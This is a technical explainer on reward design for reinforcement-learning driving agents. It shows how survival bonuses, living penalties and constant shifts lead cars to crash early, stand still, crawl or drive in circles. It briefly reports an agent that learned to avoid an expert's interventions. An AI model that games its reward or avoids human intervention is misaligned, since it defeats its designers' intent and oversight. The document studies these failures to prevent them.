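The developers then switched the protection off and built their own, with a penalty for gaps under 5 metres, an automatic emergency brake for gaps under 2.5 metres, and a collision penalty of 1. The car began to crash. The emergency brake accounted for only the next tenth of a second, which is too short when a car is closing fast, so they replaced it with a filter that capped unsafe accelerations. They also added a spacing penalty whose weight rose if the car broke the limit too often, but the car still crashed.

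They then looked at the reward. An ordinary step earned about −0.5, so a full episode earned about −2,500. Crashing at step 100 avoided about 2,450 of that penalty and added a crash penalty of 1. The figure of −0.5 fits the project's other results. *PPO Refactoring* gives returns of about −1,500 and −5,000 for two trained versions of the car with SUMO's protection on, or about −0.3 and −1 per step over a full episode.

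Discounting does not remove the incentive. The developers used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, an actor-critic method) in these runs, and *Algorithms* lists a discount factor of 0.99 for it. At that factor, a loss of 0.5 per step has a present value of up to 49.5, still about fifty times the collision penalty. The penalty for small gaps would not have made up the difference, because a car that covered the last 5 metres at 5 metres per second would lose less than 30 to it before contact, and far less if the developers also divided this penalty by 100.

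Good driving would hardly have helped either. Staying on the road was worth more than an immediate crash only if the car lost less than about 0.01 per step. With the project's default weights, a gap error of 1.4 metres brings a penalty that large even when every speed is exactly right.

The developers conclude that no fixed collision penalty can reliably solve this, because the size needed depends on the length of the episode and the scale of the reward. This is slightly overstated when future rewards are discounted, since a penalty of 50 would outweigh a loss of 0.5 per step however long the episode was. But an agent early in training loses more than 0.5 per step. By the project's own figures, the worst possible step with four vehicles brings a loss of about 8.8, and it would take a penalty of nearly 870 to outweigh a long run of such steps.

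Large penalties had already caused trouble in this project. An earlier version of the reward subtracted 100, before any scaling, whenever the gap fell below 5 metres. At one stage the developers rescaled all rewards by their recent spread, a common way to stabilise training. The penalties inflated the spread, so the rescaling shrank the ordinary rewards for speed and spacing. Training collapsed repeatedly, partly because the developers had also removed a smooth limit on the car's acceleration. Training became stable when they restored the limit, but they eventually dropped the rescaling too.

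They also tried reporting each collision as a truncation, so that the learner would still count the future losses, but judged that this added complexity without removing the incentive to crash early.

### A reward that is never negative

The developers proposed a solution from EnduRL, another project that trains cars on a ring road. EnduRL uses a reward function from Flow, a library for reinforcement learning in traffic. The function takes the maximum allowed deviation from a target speed, measured over all the vehicles together, subtracts the actual deviation and divides the result by that maximum. The reward lies between 0 and 1, and a crash earns 0. According to comments in the code, this is meant to make ending an episode early through a collision its own punishment. highway-env forbids negative rewards in most of its tasks for the same reason.

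For the ring road, the developers turned their total cost $J$, before the division by 100, into

$$r = \frac{\max(J_{\max} - J,\ 0)}{J_{\max}}$$

where $J_{\max}$ is the cost of the worst possible step, 875.9 with four vehicles. The step that used to earn −0.5 has a cost of 50, so it now earns 0.94. A full episode of such steps earns about 4,700 and a crash at step 100 earns about 94. The car would lose nearly everything by crashing early, and the loss grows with the length of the episode. Mediocre driving is now also close to the maximum of 1, so the reward for driving better is small compared with the reward for still being there.

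*Reward Redesign* recommends using the new reward with SUMO's protection switched back on, but this proposal has a flaw. The protection prevents nearly all crashes, so almost every episode runs to its time limit. Adding a constant to every step then adds the same total to every policy, and rescaling does not change how the policies rank. If always accelerating was the best policy under the old reward, it should stay the best, or very nearly, under the new one. The new reward removes the gain from crashing but does not give the car more control over its speed.

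The developers kept the protection off and used their own filter. *Lagrangian PPO Reward Tuning* reports that under the new reward, the car at first chose almost no acceleration and sometimes slowed to about 1 metre per second, while its gap to the vehicle ahead swung between 0 and 200 metres. The developers blamed the target speed, which jumped whenever the lead vehicle changed speed. They replaced it with a 20-second average and fixed the desired gap at 20 metres. After retraining for 800,000 steps, the car followed the lead vehicle for whole episodes of about 4,700 steps without crashing.

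*Lagrangian PPO* describes a later version, trained for 1.5 million steps, that also drove without crashing. By then the developers had added a collision penalty of 1 as well, because a car that crashed could otherwise receive a normal reward for that step. The filter was still changing between 2% and 16% of the car's actions, and the tuning notes attribute the car's safety to this filter rather than to anything the car had learned.

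These results are consistent with the new reward having worked, but they do not prove it. The crash-free runs also differ from the crashing ones in the smoothed target and the fixed gap, and the later version adds the collision penalty. *Reward Redesign* attributes the crashes to the negative reward alone, while *Lagrangian PPO* attributes them to the negative reward combined with the jumping target speed. The only source for the case is the project's own notes, which give no crash counts and no pair of runs that differ only in the reward. The incentive to crash was so large that escaping the penalty is a very plausible explanation, but some of the crashes may have been due to bad driving.

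The new reward opened another loophole. The car learned to slow down and let the lead vehicle go all the way round the ring. One of the simulated human drivers then ended up in front of the car, at about the desired gap, and the car earned roughly 0.76 per step without following the lead vehicle. The later version, which did follow, earned about 0.85 per step, although the developers may have changed the weights in between. They first tried a penalty for falling too far behind, but the car was still falling behind after 400,000 steps of training. They then changed the filter to force the car to accelerate whenever the gap to the lead vehicle was about to exceed 40 metres.

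## Standing still or crawling to collect a survival bonus

Making the reward positive or zero at every step removed the ring-road car's gain from crashing. But with such a reward, a car earns more the longer the episode lasts. Arriving ends the episode on most trips, so the car can gain by delaying its arrival.

With a survival bonus of 1 per step on the example road ($b = 1$), crashing at step 10 returns 10 − 20 = −10, so the reward discourages it. But standing still returns 500, compared with 150 for a normal drive. Arriving at step 100 earns the goal bonus of 50 but loses 400 further steps of survival bonus, so the goal bonus would have to exceed 400 for arriving to score higher than standing still.

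If $T$ is the time limit, $N$ the number of steps in a normal drive and $B$ the goal bonus, then standing still scores higher when

$$B < b(T - N)$$

The time limit matters as much as the bonus here. If the limit rises from 500 steps to 1,000, the goal bonus has to exceed 900, even though the road and the trip stay the same.

Even a very large goal bonus does not make the car drive faster. A car that crawls and reaches the goal on the last permitted step collects 500 in survival bonuses plus the goal bonus, for a return of 550. Raising the goal bonus adds the same amount to the returns of the slow and quick trips, so the slow trip's return stays 400 higher.

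Discounting changes this, because a late goal bonus then counts for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each step of delay earns another 1 but shrinks the goal bonus by 1%, so arriving promptly becomes the best policy once the goal bonus exceeds 99:

| What the car does | No discounting, goal bonus 50 | $\gamma = 0.99$, goal bonus 50 | $\gamma = 0.99$, goal bonus 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives at step 100 | 150 | 81.9 | 118.9 |
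| Crawls and arrives at step 500 | 550 | 99.7 | 100.3 |
| Stands still for 500 steps | 500 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

A survival bonus that is harmless in one training run can therefore ruin another that has the same reward but a different discount factor.

### Open and hidden bonuses

The small reward for each collision-free step that Delavari and colleagues mention is an explicit survival bonus. Other reward functions contain a hidden one, a term that is meant to measure good driving but stays positive when the car is not moving. Adding up the reward terms for a car at zero speed, in the middle of its lane and pointing the right way, reveals this bonus.

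Some rewards that look suspicious pass this check. Huegle and colleagues' reward of 1 per step comes with a speed term, which Knox and colleagues give in full:

$$R = 1 - \frac{|v - v_{\text{desired}}|}{v_{\text{desired}}}$$

Changing lanes also deducts 0.01. At zero speed the fraction equals 1 and cancels the bonus, so a stationary car earns nothing.

The self-play reward in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* gives the car a small bonus at every step for being near the lane centre and pointing along the road, even when it is stationary. At the highest settings used in training, a perfectly placed stationary car earns about 0.00027 per step, or 0.0027 per second. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25, and waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. The car would have to stand still for about 93 seconds to earn as much as it would for reaching one waypoint, and the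 longest training episode lasts 40 seconds. A third term, worth up to 0.00025 per step, applies only above 2.5 metres per second, which further favours driving.

The cars still became blocked in 17% of the CARLA scenarios. The researchers attribute this to standoffs with oncoming vehicles and unfamiliar tight turns, which are much more plausible causes than a survival bonus because the reward for standing still was so small.

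### A speed reward that is positive at zero speed

*End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes the agent mentioned earlier, whose episode ended if it stood still without cause. The agent learned to drive through CARLA's towns with a single front camera, and it won the camera-only track of the CARLA Challenge, an open competition. In training it had no destination and followed a route with randomly chosen turns until something went wrong, so its return depended on how long it lasted and how well it drove.

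Knox and colleagues give the reward, with some details from correspondence:

$$R = \left(1 - \frac{|v_{\text{desired}} - v|}{40}\right) + 0.5\,r_{\text{position}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{heading}}$$

Speeds are in km/h. The position and heading terms are 0 when the car is exactly on its path and aligned with it, and fall to −1 as it drifts or turns away. The simulator supplies the desired speed, which drops towards zero as the car approaches a red light or an obstacle.

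When the desired speed is 30 km/h, a stationary car earns 1 − 30/40 = 0.25 per step, while a car driving perfectly earns 1. Knox and colleagues assumed 30 km/h as a typical speed because the maximum was 40, but according to Toromanoff and colleagues, the desired speed is 40 km/h everywhere except near lights and obstacles. A stationary car would then earn nothing on an open road, 0.5 where the desired speed has fallen to 20 km/h, and the full 1 at a red light.

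So the hidden bonus is largest where the car should stop, and it is useful there. In one experiment, Toromanoff and colleagues kept the desired speed constant, so the car could learn about red lights and pedestrians only from the penalty of 1 and the end of the episode. It passed 31% of traffic lights without a violation and 42% of pedestrians without a collision. In the other runs, these figures were at least 98% and 77%. Rewarding the car for standing at a red light taught it to brake, so simply deleting the standstill reward would have been a poor remedy.

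Dividing by the desired speed instead of 40, as Huegle and colleagues did, would remove the reward for standing still on an open road. But the formula would be undefined at a red light, where the desired speed is zero.

Toromanoff and colleagues instead ended the episode, with a reward of −1, if the car was stuck with no obstacle or red light to justify it. Knox and colleagues estimate the returns for a 1 km trip at ten steps per second, assuming that the rule allows the car 10 seconds at zero speed:

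| What the car does | Return |
|---|---|
| Stands still until the rule ends the episode | 25 |
| Drives perfectly, then crashes halfway | 599 |
| Completes the trip | 1,200 |

The first figure should be 24, since the ending gives the −1, but the order is clear either way. Under this reward, standing still has no advantage for a car that can drive.

The rule may still allow crawling. Knox and colleagues describe it as applying at zero speed, and a car creeping at 1 km/h would earn 0.275 per step when the desired speed was 30 km/h. Toromanoff and colleagues report no crawling. Their best cars crossed about 76% of the intersections in a difficult test town. They chose the percentage of intersections crossed as their main score partly because a car that never moves never runs a red light or hits a pedestrian.

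### When a small standstill reward beats driving

A car that keeps crashing can prefer to stand still even if that earns only a quarter of the reward for driving. Suppose a car earns $u$ per step by standing still and $d$ per step by driving, and each step of driving has a probability $h$ of a crash, which brings a penalty of $K$ and ends the episode. Assume for now that standing still never ends the episode, so standing still forever has a discounted return of $u/(1-\gamma)$.

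Compare that with driving for one step and then standing still forever. The extra step of driving gains $d - u$. If the car crashes, it loses $K$ and also every later standstill reward. Driving is therefore better on average only when

$$d - u > h\left(K + \frac{\gamma u}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $u = 0.25$, $K = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bracket comes to 25.75. Nearly all of that is lost standstill reward, so the collision penalty hardly matters. For driving to be better than standing still, a car that earns 1 per step must last about 34 steps, or 3.4 seconds, between crashes. A half-trained car wanders across the lane at the wrong speed and earns less. If it averages 0.5 per step, it must last about 103 steps, or 10 seconds. If it averages 0.25 or less, driving is no better than standing still, even if it never crashes.

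This is an obstacle early in training, because Toromanoff and colleagues also ended the episode when the car strayed more than 2 metres from the lane centre. A car that steers badly can do that within a few seconds.

If the standstill rule allows 10 seconds, it lowers the discounted return for standing still, which driving has to beat, only from 25 to about 15.5. Most of the 25 comes from the first 100 steps, before the rule takes effect.

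### Waiting through green lights

In the clearest observed case, Jaeger and colleagues saw the Roach car wait at green lights because it received the speed reward in full for standing at red ones.

A rough calculation shows why waiting at red lights is attractive. Toromanoff and colleagues put CARLA's lights at green 25% of the time. If a stationary car earns 1 per step at red and nothing at green, it averages about 0.75 per step without any risk. Using that as $u$ in the inequality, with $d = 1$ and the other values as before, driving is better only if the car lasts about 300 steps (30 seconds) between crashes, compared with 3.4 seconds on a road where standing still earns 0.25. These figures are from Toromanoff and colleagues, not Roach, and their own rule would end the episode if the car waited too long at a green light.

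This account also fits the fact that many of the cars later stopped waiting, because a car that improves enough gains more by driving.

Jaeger and colleagues designed a reward for route completion that gives the car nothing for waiting, even at a red light, and cannot total more than 100. They kept the collision penalty small so that a policy early in training would not score worse by driving than by standing still.

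This reward gives the car less guidance, which was a disadvantage at first. With 256 samples per update, the car's driving score was only 21, worse than with Roach's reward. With 1,024 samples per update, where training on Roach's reward got stuck, it reached 38. A modified version trained on 300 million samples reached 64. The two designs differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the standstill reward, but it does show that a car can learn to drive in CARLA without one.

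### The highway car that became too conservative

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report a related problem in highway-env. They used PPO to train a car to drive on a four-lane motorway among vehicles that followed fixed rules. Their first speed reward applied to every second in which the car's speed was positive. The car learned to avoid collisions but did not drive fast and became "too conservative".

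That reward is effectively a survival bonus, because every moving car earns it at the same rate. The episodes lasted about 40 seconds and had no destination. A car that followed slow traffic throughout would earn as much from this term as one that overtook everybody, with less risk of a collision.

The evidence for this case is thin. Srinivasan and colleagues mention the discarded reward in only a few sentences and give no speeds, collision rates or training curves. They measured average reward and survival time only for later versions of the car, because they were mainly studying how to train other vehicles to cause crashes. "Too conservative" probably means driving slowly rather than standing still, because the simulated car had a minimum speed.

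They replaced the term with a reward of 0.5 for accelerating or holding the maximum speed, and nothing otherwise. At first they set the value too high, and the car accelerated until it crashed. Their final reward still includes a smaller time bonus of 0.3 for every step in the rightmost lane, at any speed. A slow car in that lane therefore still earns 0.3 per step, but a fast one earns 0.8.

### Simulated traffic that stalled

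Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, describe a more recent case, though it involves neither reinforcement learning nor a survival bonus. They trained a generative model on recorded traffic. Given about a second of real movement, the model generates the next 8 seconds for up to 128 road users, called agents. A user can steer it towards a higher score on safety, map compliance, speed or acceleration.

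The speed score is a sum of penalties for moving and turning, so despite its name, it is highest for an agent that never moves. In an early version of the model, steering the model towards a higher speed score left 75.9% of agents stalled, meaning they moved less than 0.1 metres in a tenth of a second. Average speed was 61% of that in the recordings. Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking.

In the early version, 75.9% of the steered agents counted as stalled, but so did 65.1% in the main model, where the average speed was 94.7% of the recorded speed. Steering had added only 2.1 percentage points to the main model's figure, so about 63% were stationary without it, presumably because real streets are full of parked and waiting vehicles. The 75.9% therefore overstates the problem, since it is only about 11 percentage points above the main model's figure. The early version's drop in average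 speed is better evidence that something went wrong.

The reason the stalling stopped is less clear. The main model assigns safety and map scores more smoothly than the early version, but only 65.4% of agents stalled in a third version that used the old scoring. Both that version and the main model were trained for 200,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for the early version, and both included other training changes.

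Every simulation lasted 8 seconds, so no agent could earn more by prolonging it. The agents stalled because movement itself lowered the score. Under steering, the early version's speed score rose by 51.3 and the main model's by only 8.15, so anyone who looked only at the score would have preferred the version that stalled.

### Do slow laps earn more?

AWS DeepRacer is a small racing car that people train in simulation and can then run on a physical track. One of the sample rewards AWS publishes is for staying inside the two borders. At each step, regardless of speed, the car earns 1 if all its wheels are on the track and it keeps a small distance from the edge, and 0.001 otherwise. AWS says this reward is easy to understand and lets the agent find the best path for a lap, but is likely to take longer to train.

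A survival bonus of 1 per step does not favour faster laps. If the episode ends after one lap, a car that takes 150 steps earns 150 and a car that takes 300 steps earns 300. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are 77.9 and 95.1, so the slower lap still earns 22% more. If the episode continues until the car leaves the track, speed affects the return only because a slower car is less likely to run off.

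Another AWS sample, for avoiding obstacles, gives an even larger reward per step, with about 1 for staying inside the borders and 4 for keeping clear of the next object. A car that stopped a metre short of a stationary obstacle would earn about 5 per step until the episode ended.

These calculations come from the published code. AWS gives no lap times for cars trained with either reward, so the calculations do not show that any car learned to drive slowly. A car whose slowest available action still moves it forward could not stop, but it could drive slowly.

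The same reward of 1 per step is harmless in *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Viitala, Boney and colleagues, 2020). In this benchmark, a real miniature car costing about $250 learns to steer round small indoor tracks. In the first task, the car earns 1 at every step until it leaves the track, when it loses 10 and the episode ends. The maximum return of 1,000 corresponds to three completed laps.

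This reward is purely a survival bonus, but the environment makes it safe by fixing the car's speed and letting the agent control only the steering. The car cannot stop or crawl, and the track is only twice as wide as the car, which leaves little room to circle on the spot. The longer the car stays on the track, the further it has to travel, so time is a good measure of progress.

In a later task the car also controls its speed, so under the first reward it could have collected 1 per step without moving. Viitala and colleagues changed the reward for this task. The car earns a reward proportional to its speed at each step, up to 1 at full speed and nothing when it stands still. If it leaves the track, it loses ten times what a step at that speed earns. With reinforcement learning, the car eventually drove faster than a human operator.

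### Telling the two kinds of idling apart

Many CARLA researchers add rules against idling. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) ends the episode if the car idles or fails to start. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) ends it with a penalty of 50 if the car fails to cover 3 metres in 500 steps. Such rules are weak evidence that a car actually idled, and they don't show why one would. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts 100 if the car is almost stationary after the first 10 seconds, to keep it from getting stuck. Without that penalty, a stationary car with its wheels straight would earn exactly zero, so the penalty cannot have been meant to counter a survival bonus.

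A car that stands still to collect a bonus looks the same as one that stands still to avoid a large collision penalty. Suppose two half-trained cars each earn 0.5 per step while driving, with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second. The first earns 0.25 per step at a standstill and loses 1 in a collision, while the second earns nothing at a standstill and loses 50 in a collision. By the inequality above, each needs to last about 10 seconds between crashes before driving is better. Retraining both from scratch with no collision penalty would tell them apart. The second car would then lose nothing by driving, but the first would still need to last about 10 seconds, because a crash would end its standstill reward. Removing the standstill reward instead, while keeping the collision penalties, should get the first car moving and make no difference to the second.

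## Why adding a constant to every reward changes the best policy

On the example road, changing only the constant $b$ can produce either crashing early or standing still, even though they look like opposite faults. Of the three options, the deliberate crash has the highest return when $b = -1$, the drive to the goal when $b = 0$, and standing still when $b = 1$.

The proof is short. If an episode lasts $T$ steps and has return $G$, adding $b$ to every reward gives

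$$G' = (R_1 + b) + (R_2 + b) + \dots + (R_T + b) = G + bT$$

Now take two policies with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$ and average episode lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$. After the change, the gap between them is

$$J_1' - J_2' = (J_1 - J_2) + b(L_1 - L_2)$$

If two policies' episodes last equally long on average, adding a constant to every reward changes both expected totals by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. If the average lengths differ, a large enough constant can put the worse policy ahead: a positive one if its episodes are longer, or a negative one if they are shorter.

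*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument with a small grid world in which the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. If the agent gains 1 per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal.

Adding a constant $b$ to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged in tasks that never end. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the constant adds $b/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state, and *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves that the agent's preferences between actions stay the same. An episode that ends can be treated as one that continues forever in a final state with a reward of 0. Adding $b$ normally doesn't change those later zeros, so the total amount added depends on how long the episode lasts, which can change the ranking of policies.

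The fix is to keep adding the constant after the episode ends, or to add its whole future value at the last step. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) treats a constant as a case of potential-based shaping, which computes extra reward from a score given to each state. Shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the final state's score is zero, so the last step has to add $b/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $b$. With $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100, and every episode's discounted return rises by exactly 100, however long it lasts. The fix also makes a living penalty pointless, because arriving sooner no longer reduces the total penalty.

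Adding a constant to every reward can ruin training even when it doesn't change the best policy. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added 100 to every reward in simulated robot tasks that never end, and almost every combination of task and algorithm failed badly. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) suggests a reason for this in one common version of PPO, where the actor and critic share a limit on update size. The constant gives the critic a huge value to learn, and the critic's errors use up the shared limit, so the policy hardly changes.

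### Two statements in the highway-env documentation

The documentation for highway-env justifies rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 by stating that shifting and scaling them does not change the optimal policy. The same note forbids negative rewards because they may encourage an agent to end the episode early by crashing. This contradicts the first claim, since it implies that shifting rewards below zero may change the optimal policy.

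Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when a collision ends the episode and the car receives no further reward. It is harmless if a car that collides stays in the simulation until a fixed time limit, or if it keeps receiving the constant after the crash.

The rescaling can therefore change the best policy. Suppose that the speed term in highway-env's formula runs from 0 to 0.4 and that a collision subtracts 1. Before rescaling, no ordinary step has a negative reward, so the car has no reason to crash. The rescaling adds 1 to each reward and divides the result by 1.4, so that rewards run from 0 to 1. The slowest permitted driving now earns 0.71 per step and the fastest earns 1, so most of the reward is a survival bonus.

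Rescaling the reward greatly reduces the crash risk worth taking. Assume a discount factor of 0.99, a slow car that never crashes, and episodes that end only in a crash. Before rescaling, driving fast for one step is worthwhile if the chance of a crash in that step is below 40%. After rescaling, the chance has to be below 0.4%, because a crash then also loses the car 0.71 in reward at every later step. The stricter limit is probably better for a motorway, but it comes from a change that the documentation presents as neutral.

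highway-env's parking task has no such bonus. Its reward is minus a weighted distance from the correct parking position, minus a collision term, so it is negative at every step until the car is parked. If a collision ended the episode there, crashing would pay whenever the remaining distance penalties added up to more than the collision penalty.

### The safe range on the example road

On the example road, driving beats crashing when $100b + 50 > 10b - 20$, which means $b$ is above about −0.78. Driving beats standing still when $100b + 50 > 500b$, which means $b$ is below 0.125.

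In general, let $N$ be the number of steps to the goal, $m$ the step at which the car can crash, $T$ the time limit, $B$ the goal bonus and $K$ the collision penalty. Driving is the best of the three when

$$-\frac{B + K}{N - m} < b < \frac{B}{T - N}$$

| Change to the road | Lower limit for $b$ | Upper limit for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.78 | 0.125 |
| Time limit of 1,000 steps instead of 500 | −0.78 | 0.056 |
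| Goal bonus of 200 instead of 50 | −2.44 | 0.5 |
| Collision penalty of 200 instead of 20 | −2.78 | 0.125 |
| Goal 200 steps away instead of 100 | −0.37 | 0.167 |

A bigger goal bonus widens the range at both ends, but a bigger collision penalty lowers only the bottom end, because a car that stands still never incurs it. If a simulator mixes routes of 50 to 400 steps, the longest route sets the lower limit and the shortest sets the upper one, leaving a range of −0.18 to 0.11.

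Without discounting, any positive $b$ still rewards crawling, so a designer who cares about speed has to choose a negative $b$ from this range.

These limits are for a car that always arrives. Suppose, as before, that a half-trained car sometimes crashes by accident at step 50:

| Share of attempts that arrive | Setting off is best when $b$ is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | −0.78 and 0.125 |
| 50% | −0.54 and 0.035 |
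| 20% | −0.28 and −0.014 |
| 10% | −0.16 and −0.029 |

If a car arrives one time in five, standing still is better than setting off when no constant is added to the reward. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward at every step, a "living penalty", makes setting off the best option. A small living penalty can therefore help a learner that is stuck at a standstill. If the car arrives less than about 2.4% of the time, no constant makes setting off the best option.

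### When every reward has the same sign

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a more general result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent perceives nothing and takes no more actions, and shows that the agent behaves as if death led to a state with a reward of 0 forever.

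An action that would certainly kill this agent at once is worth 0. If no reward is ever negative, the agent never takes such an action, because any future with a positive total is worth more. If every reward is negative, it always takes such an action when one is available, because any future with a negative total is worth less. The proof by Martin and colleagues excludes situations in which every action is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from rewards that lie between 0 and 1 moves them to between −1 and 0, which changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

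Driving rewards usually mix positive and negative terms, so the effect of adding a constant is less clear-cut. With $b = -0.5$, the car on the example road loses reward at every ordinary step, but driving is still best because of the goal bonus and the collision penalty. If both were 0, the safe range would shrink to the single point $b = 0$, where all three options tie. For any other $b$, its sign alone would determine the best option.

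The theorems cover only death that is certain and immediate, and they describe an agent that no real program could implement. Martin and colleagues also study an agent that has to learn about its environment. It can never observe its own death, so it becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives. That finding does not apply to a simulated car, which can crash thousands of times and learn from every crash.

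### Training on nothing but a constant

The ring-road developers changed several other things when they made their reward positive, so their results do not show the effect of the constant alone. There are cleaner tests in imitation learning, though not with cars. The always-negative reward described earlier is $\log D$, where $D$ is the second network's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. Other researchers use $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive.

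If the second network is left untrained and always outputs 0.5, the reward is a constant, either −0.69 or +0.69, whatever the agent does. This reward contains no information about the expert, so anything the agent learns comes from the constant and the rules for ending an episode.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* tried both constants, and both kinds of reward with a trained network, in five small grid worlds. The researchers ran each training three times and tested each resulting agent on 20 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent completed its task:

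| Task | What ends the episode, apart from the time limit | Constant +0.69 | Constant −0.69 | Trained, always positive | Trained, always negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross an empty room | The goal | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| Fetch a key, unlock a door, reach the goal | The goal | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Open the red door out of four | Any door | 0% | 38% | 0% | 93% |
| Open the red door, then the blue one | The blue door | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
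| Reach the goal past lava | The goal or the lava | 0% | 65% | 0% | 85% |

The two constants differ only by 1.39 per step, but the success rate in the empty room is 100% with one and 0% with the other. With always-positive rewards, including trained rewards, episodes ran to the time limit.

The experiment with four doors is a good example of termination bias. During training with the negative constant, the agent succeeded about 25% of the time. The researchers explain this by saying that it went to the nearest door, which was red one time in four. The 38% success rate in the final test is somewhat higher than this explanation would imply, but it comes from only 60 episodes.

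The study recommends a reward that can take either sign, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which reached between 91% and 100% on the five tasks. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) are less confident in this formula in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, because agents often learn to finish early with it. Early in training, the second network easily tells the agent from the expert, so the reward is mostly negative. The grid-world agents evidently got past that stage, but on the four doors this reward beat the always-negative one by only four percentage points, which is too small a difference to mean much with three training runs.

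A constant reward can also produce behaviour that looks skilled. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls into a bad position, with a positive constant as its only reward. It scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than behaviour cloning without using any demonstrations. The constant acts as a survival bonus, which suits Hopper because most of its task is staying upright.

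An always-positive reward did not suit a robot arm that had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. The arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but it learned quickly once it also received a learned reward for the finished state.

*DERAIL* ran its two three-state tests, one in which staying is correct and one in which leaving is correct, on three implementations of the same imitation method. Each episode lasted at most 10 steps, and each implementation had 15 training runs of 500,000 steps. Two of the implementations matched the expert when staying was correct and did worse than random when leaving was correct. The third showed the opposite pattern. The sign of the bias therefore depended on incidental details of how the method was coded.

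DERAIL also tested a method that learns its reward from comparisons between pairs of clips. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that such comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every reward, because both clips in a pair have the same length and the constant adds the same amount to each. In DERAIL's test every clip looked equally good, so the reward stayed at its random starting value. As a remedy, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests adding endless steps with a reward fixed at 0 after an episode ends.

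The arithmetic applies fully to driving, since the proof assumes nothing about the task, but the size of the effect may differ. The untrained rewards had no goal bonus and no penalty for touching lava, so the safe range for the constant was a single value. Most driving rewards include at least one such bonus or penalty, so a modest constant may not change the best policy. Informative rewards also helped a good deal, since agents given the trained negative reward still succeeded at least 83% of the time. But a constant has far more time to add up in driving, because a drive can last thousands of steps, while the expert's grid-world episodes lasted about 10.

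A more recent case suggests that informative rewards are not always enough. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop the agent, and the researchers at first treated each stop as a termination. A stop carried no penalty, but it cut off all later reward. The agent learned to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success rate collapsed.

### Does discounting remove the problem?

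Nearly all driving papers discount, which limits what a constant can add. Over an episode of $T$ steps it adds

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding $b$ to every reward changes the difference in return between episodes of 500 and 1,000 steps by only $0.65b$, compared with $500b$ without discounting. The objection that discounting limits the constant's effect is therefore fair, at least for standing still. On the example road, the safe range for $b$ becomes −0.68 to 0.51, and doubling the time limit lowers the upper end only to 0.505.

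But discounting does not help with the lower limit on the constant, which moves closer to zero, from −0.78 to −0.68. A crash at step 10 comes too early for discounting to offset the difference in episode length, and the goal bonus has lost nearly two thirds of its value by step 100. A weaker discount also raises the upper limit less. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a time limit of 1,000 steps, the upper limit is 0.084, not far above the 0.056 without discounting.

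Researchers in imitation learning have also found that an agent can get a higher return by putting off the goal. In an idealised version of the task in the neutral-reward study, whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.62, an agent gets a higher return by going back and forth just short of the goal than by finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states and $\gamma = 0.99$, in which going back to the start once unnecessarily raises the return from 0.77 to 1.06.

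Strong discounting also shrinks the reward for reaching the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal bonus of 50 that is 500 steps away is worth only 0.33 at the start.

Discounting can make a terrible policy look best. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can leave a pair of states, for a total reward of −2, or circle between them forever. Each lap gives a reward of −1 and then one of $\gamma$, the discount factor, so the undiscounted total falls without limit. But the discounted return of circling is −1, which beats the $-1-\gamma$ for leaving, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. The paper proposes tuning the value of the final state instead, which amounts to choosing the reward the agent keeps receiving after the episode ends.

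## Driving in circles to collect progress reward repeatedly

Designers often reward progress to discourage a car from crashing or standing still. But some progress rewards let the car earn reward repeatedly for the same stretch of road without getting closer to its destination.

A designer can check whether a reward function favors driving in circles by adding up the rewards along any path that returns the car to its starting state. If the sum is above zero, the car can repeat the loop, and without discounting its return keeps growing for as long as the episode lasts.

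Suppose a car earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses nothing for moving away. If it drives in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer to the goal during one half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other, so it earns 60 points per lap. With signed progress, which also subtracts 1 point for every metre the car moves away, each lap would earn zero.

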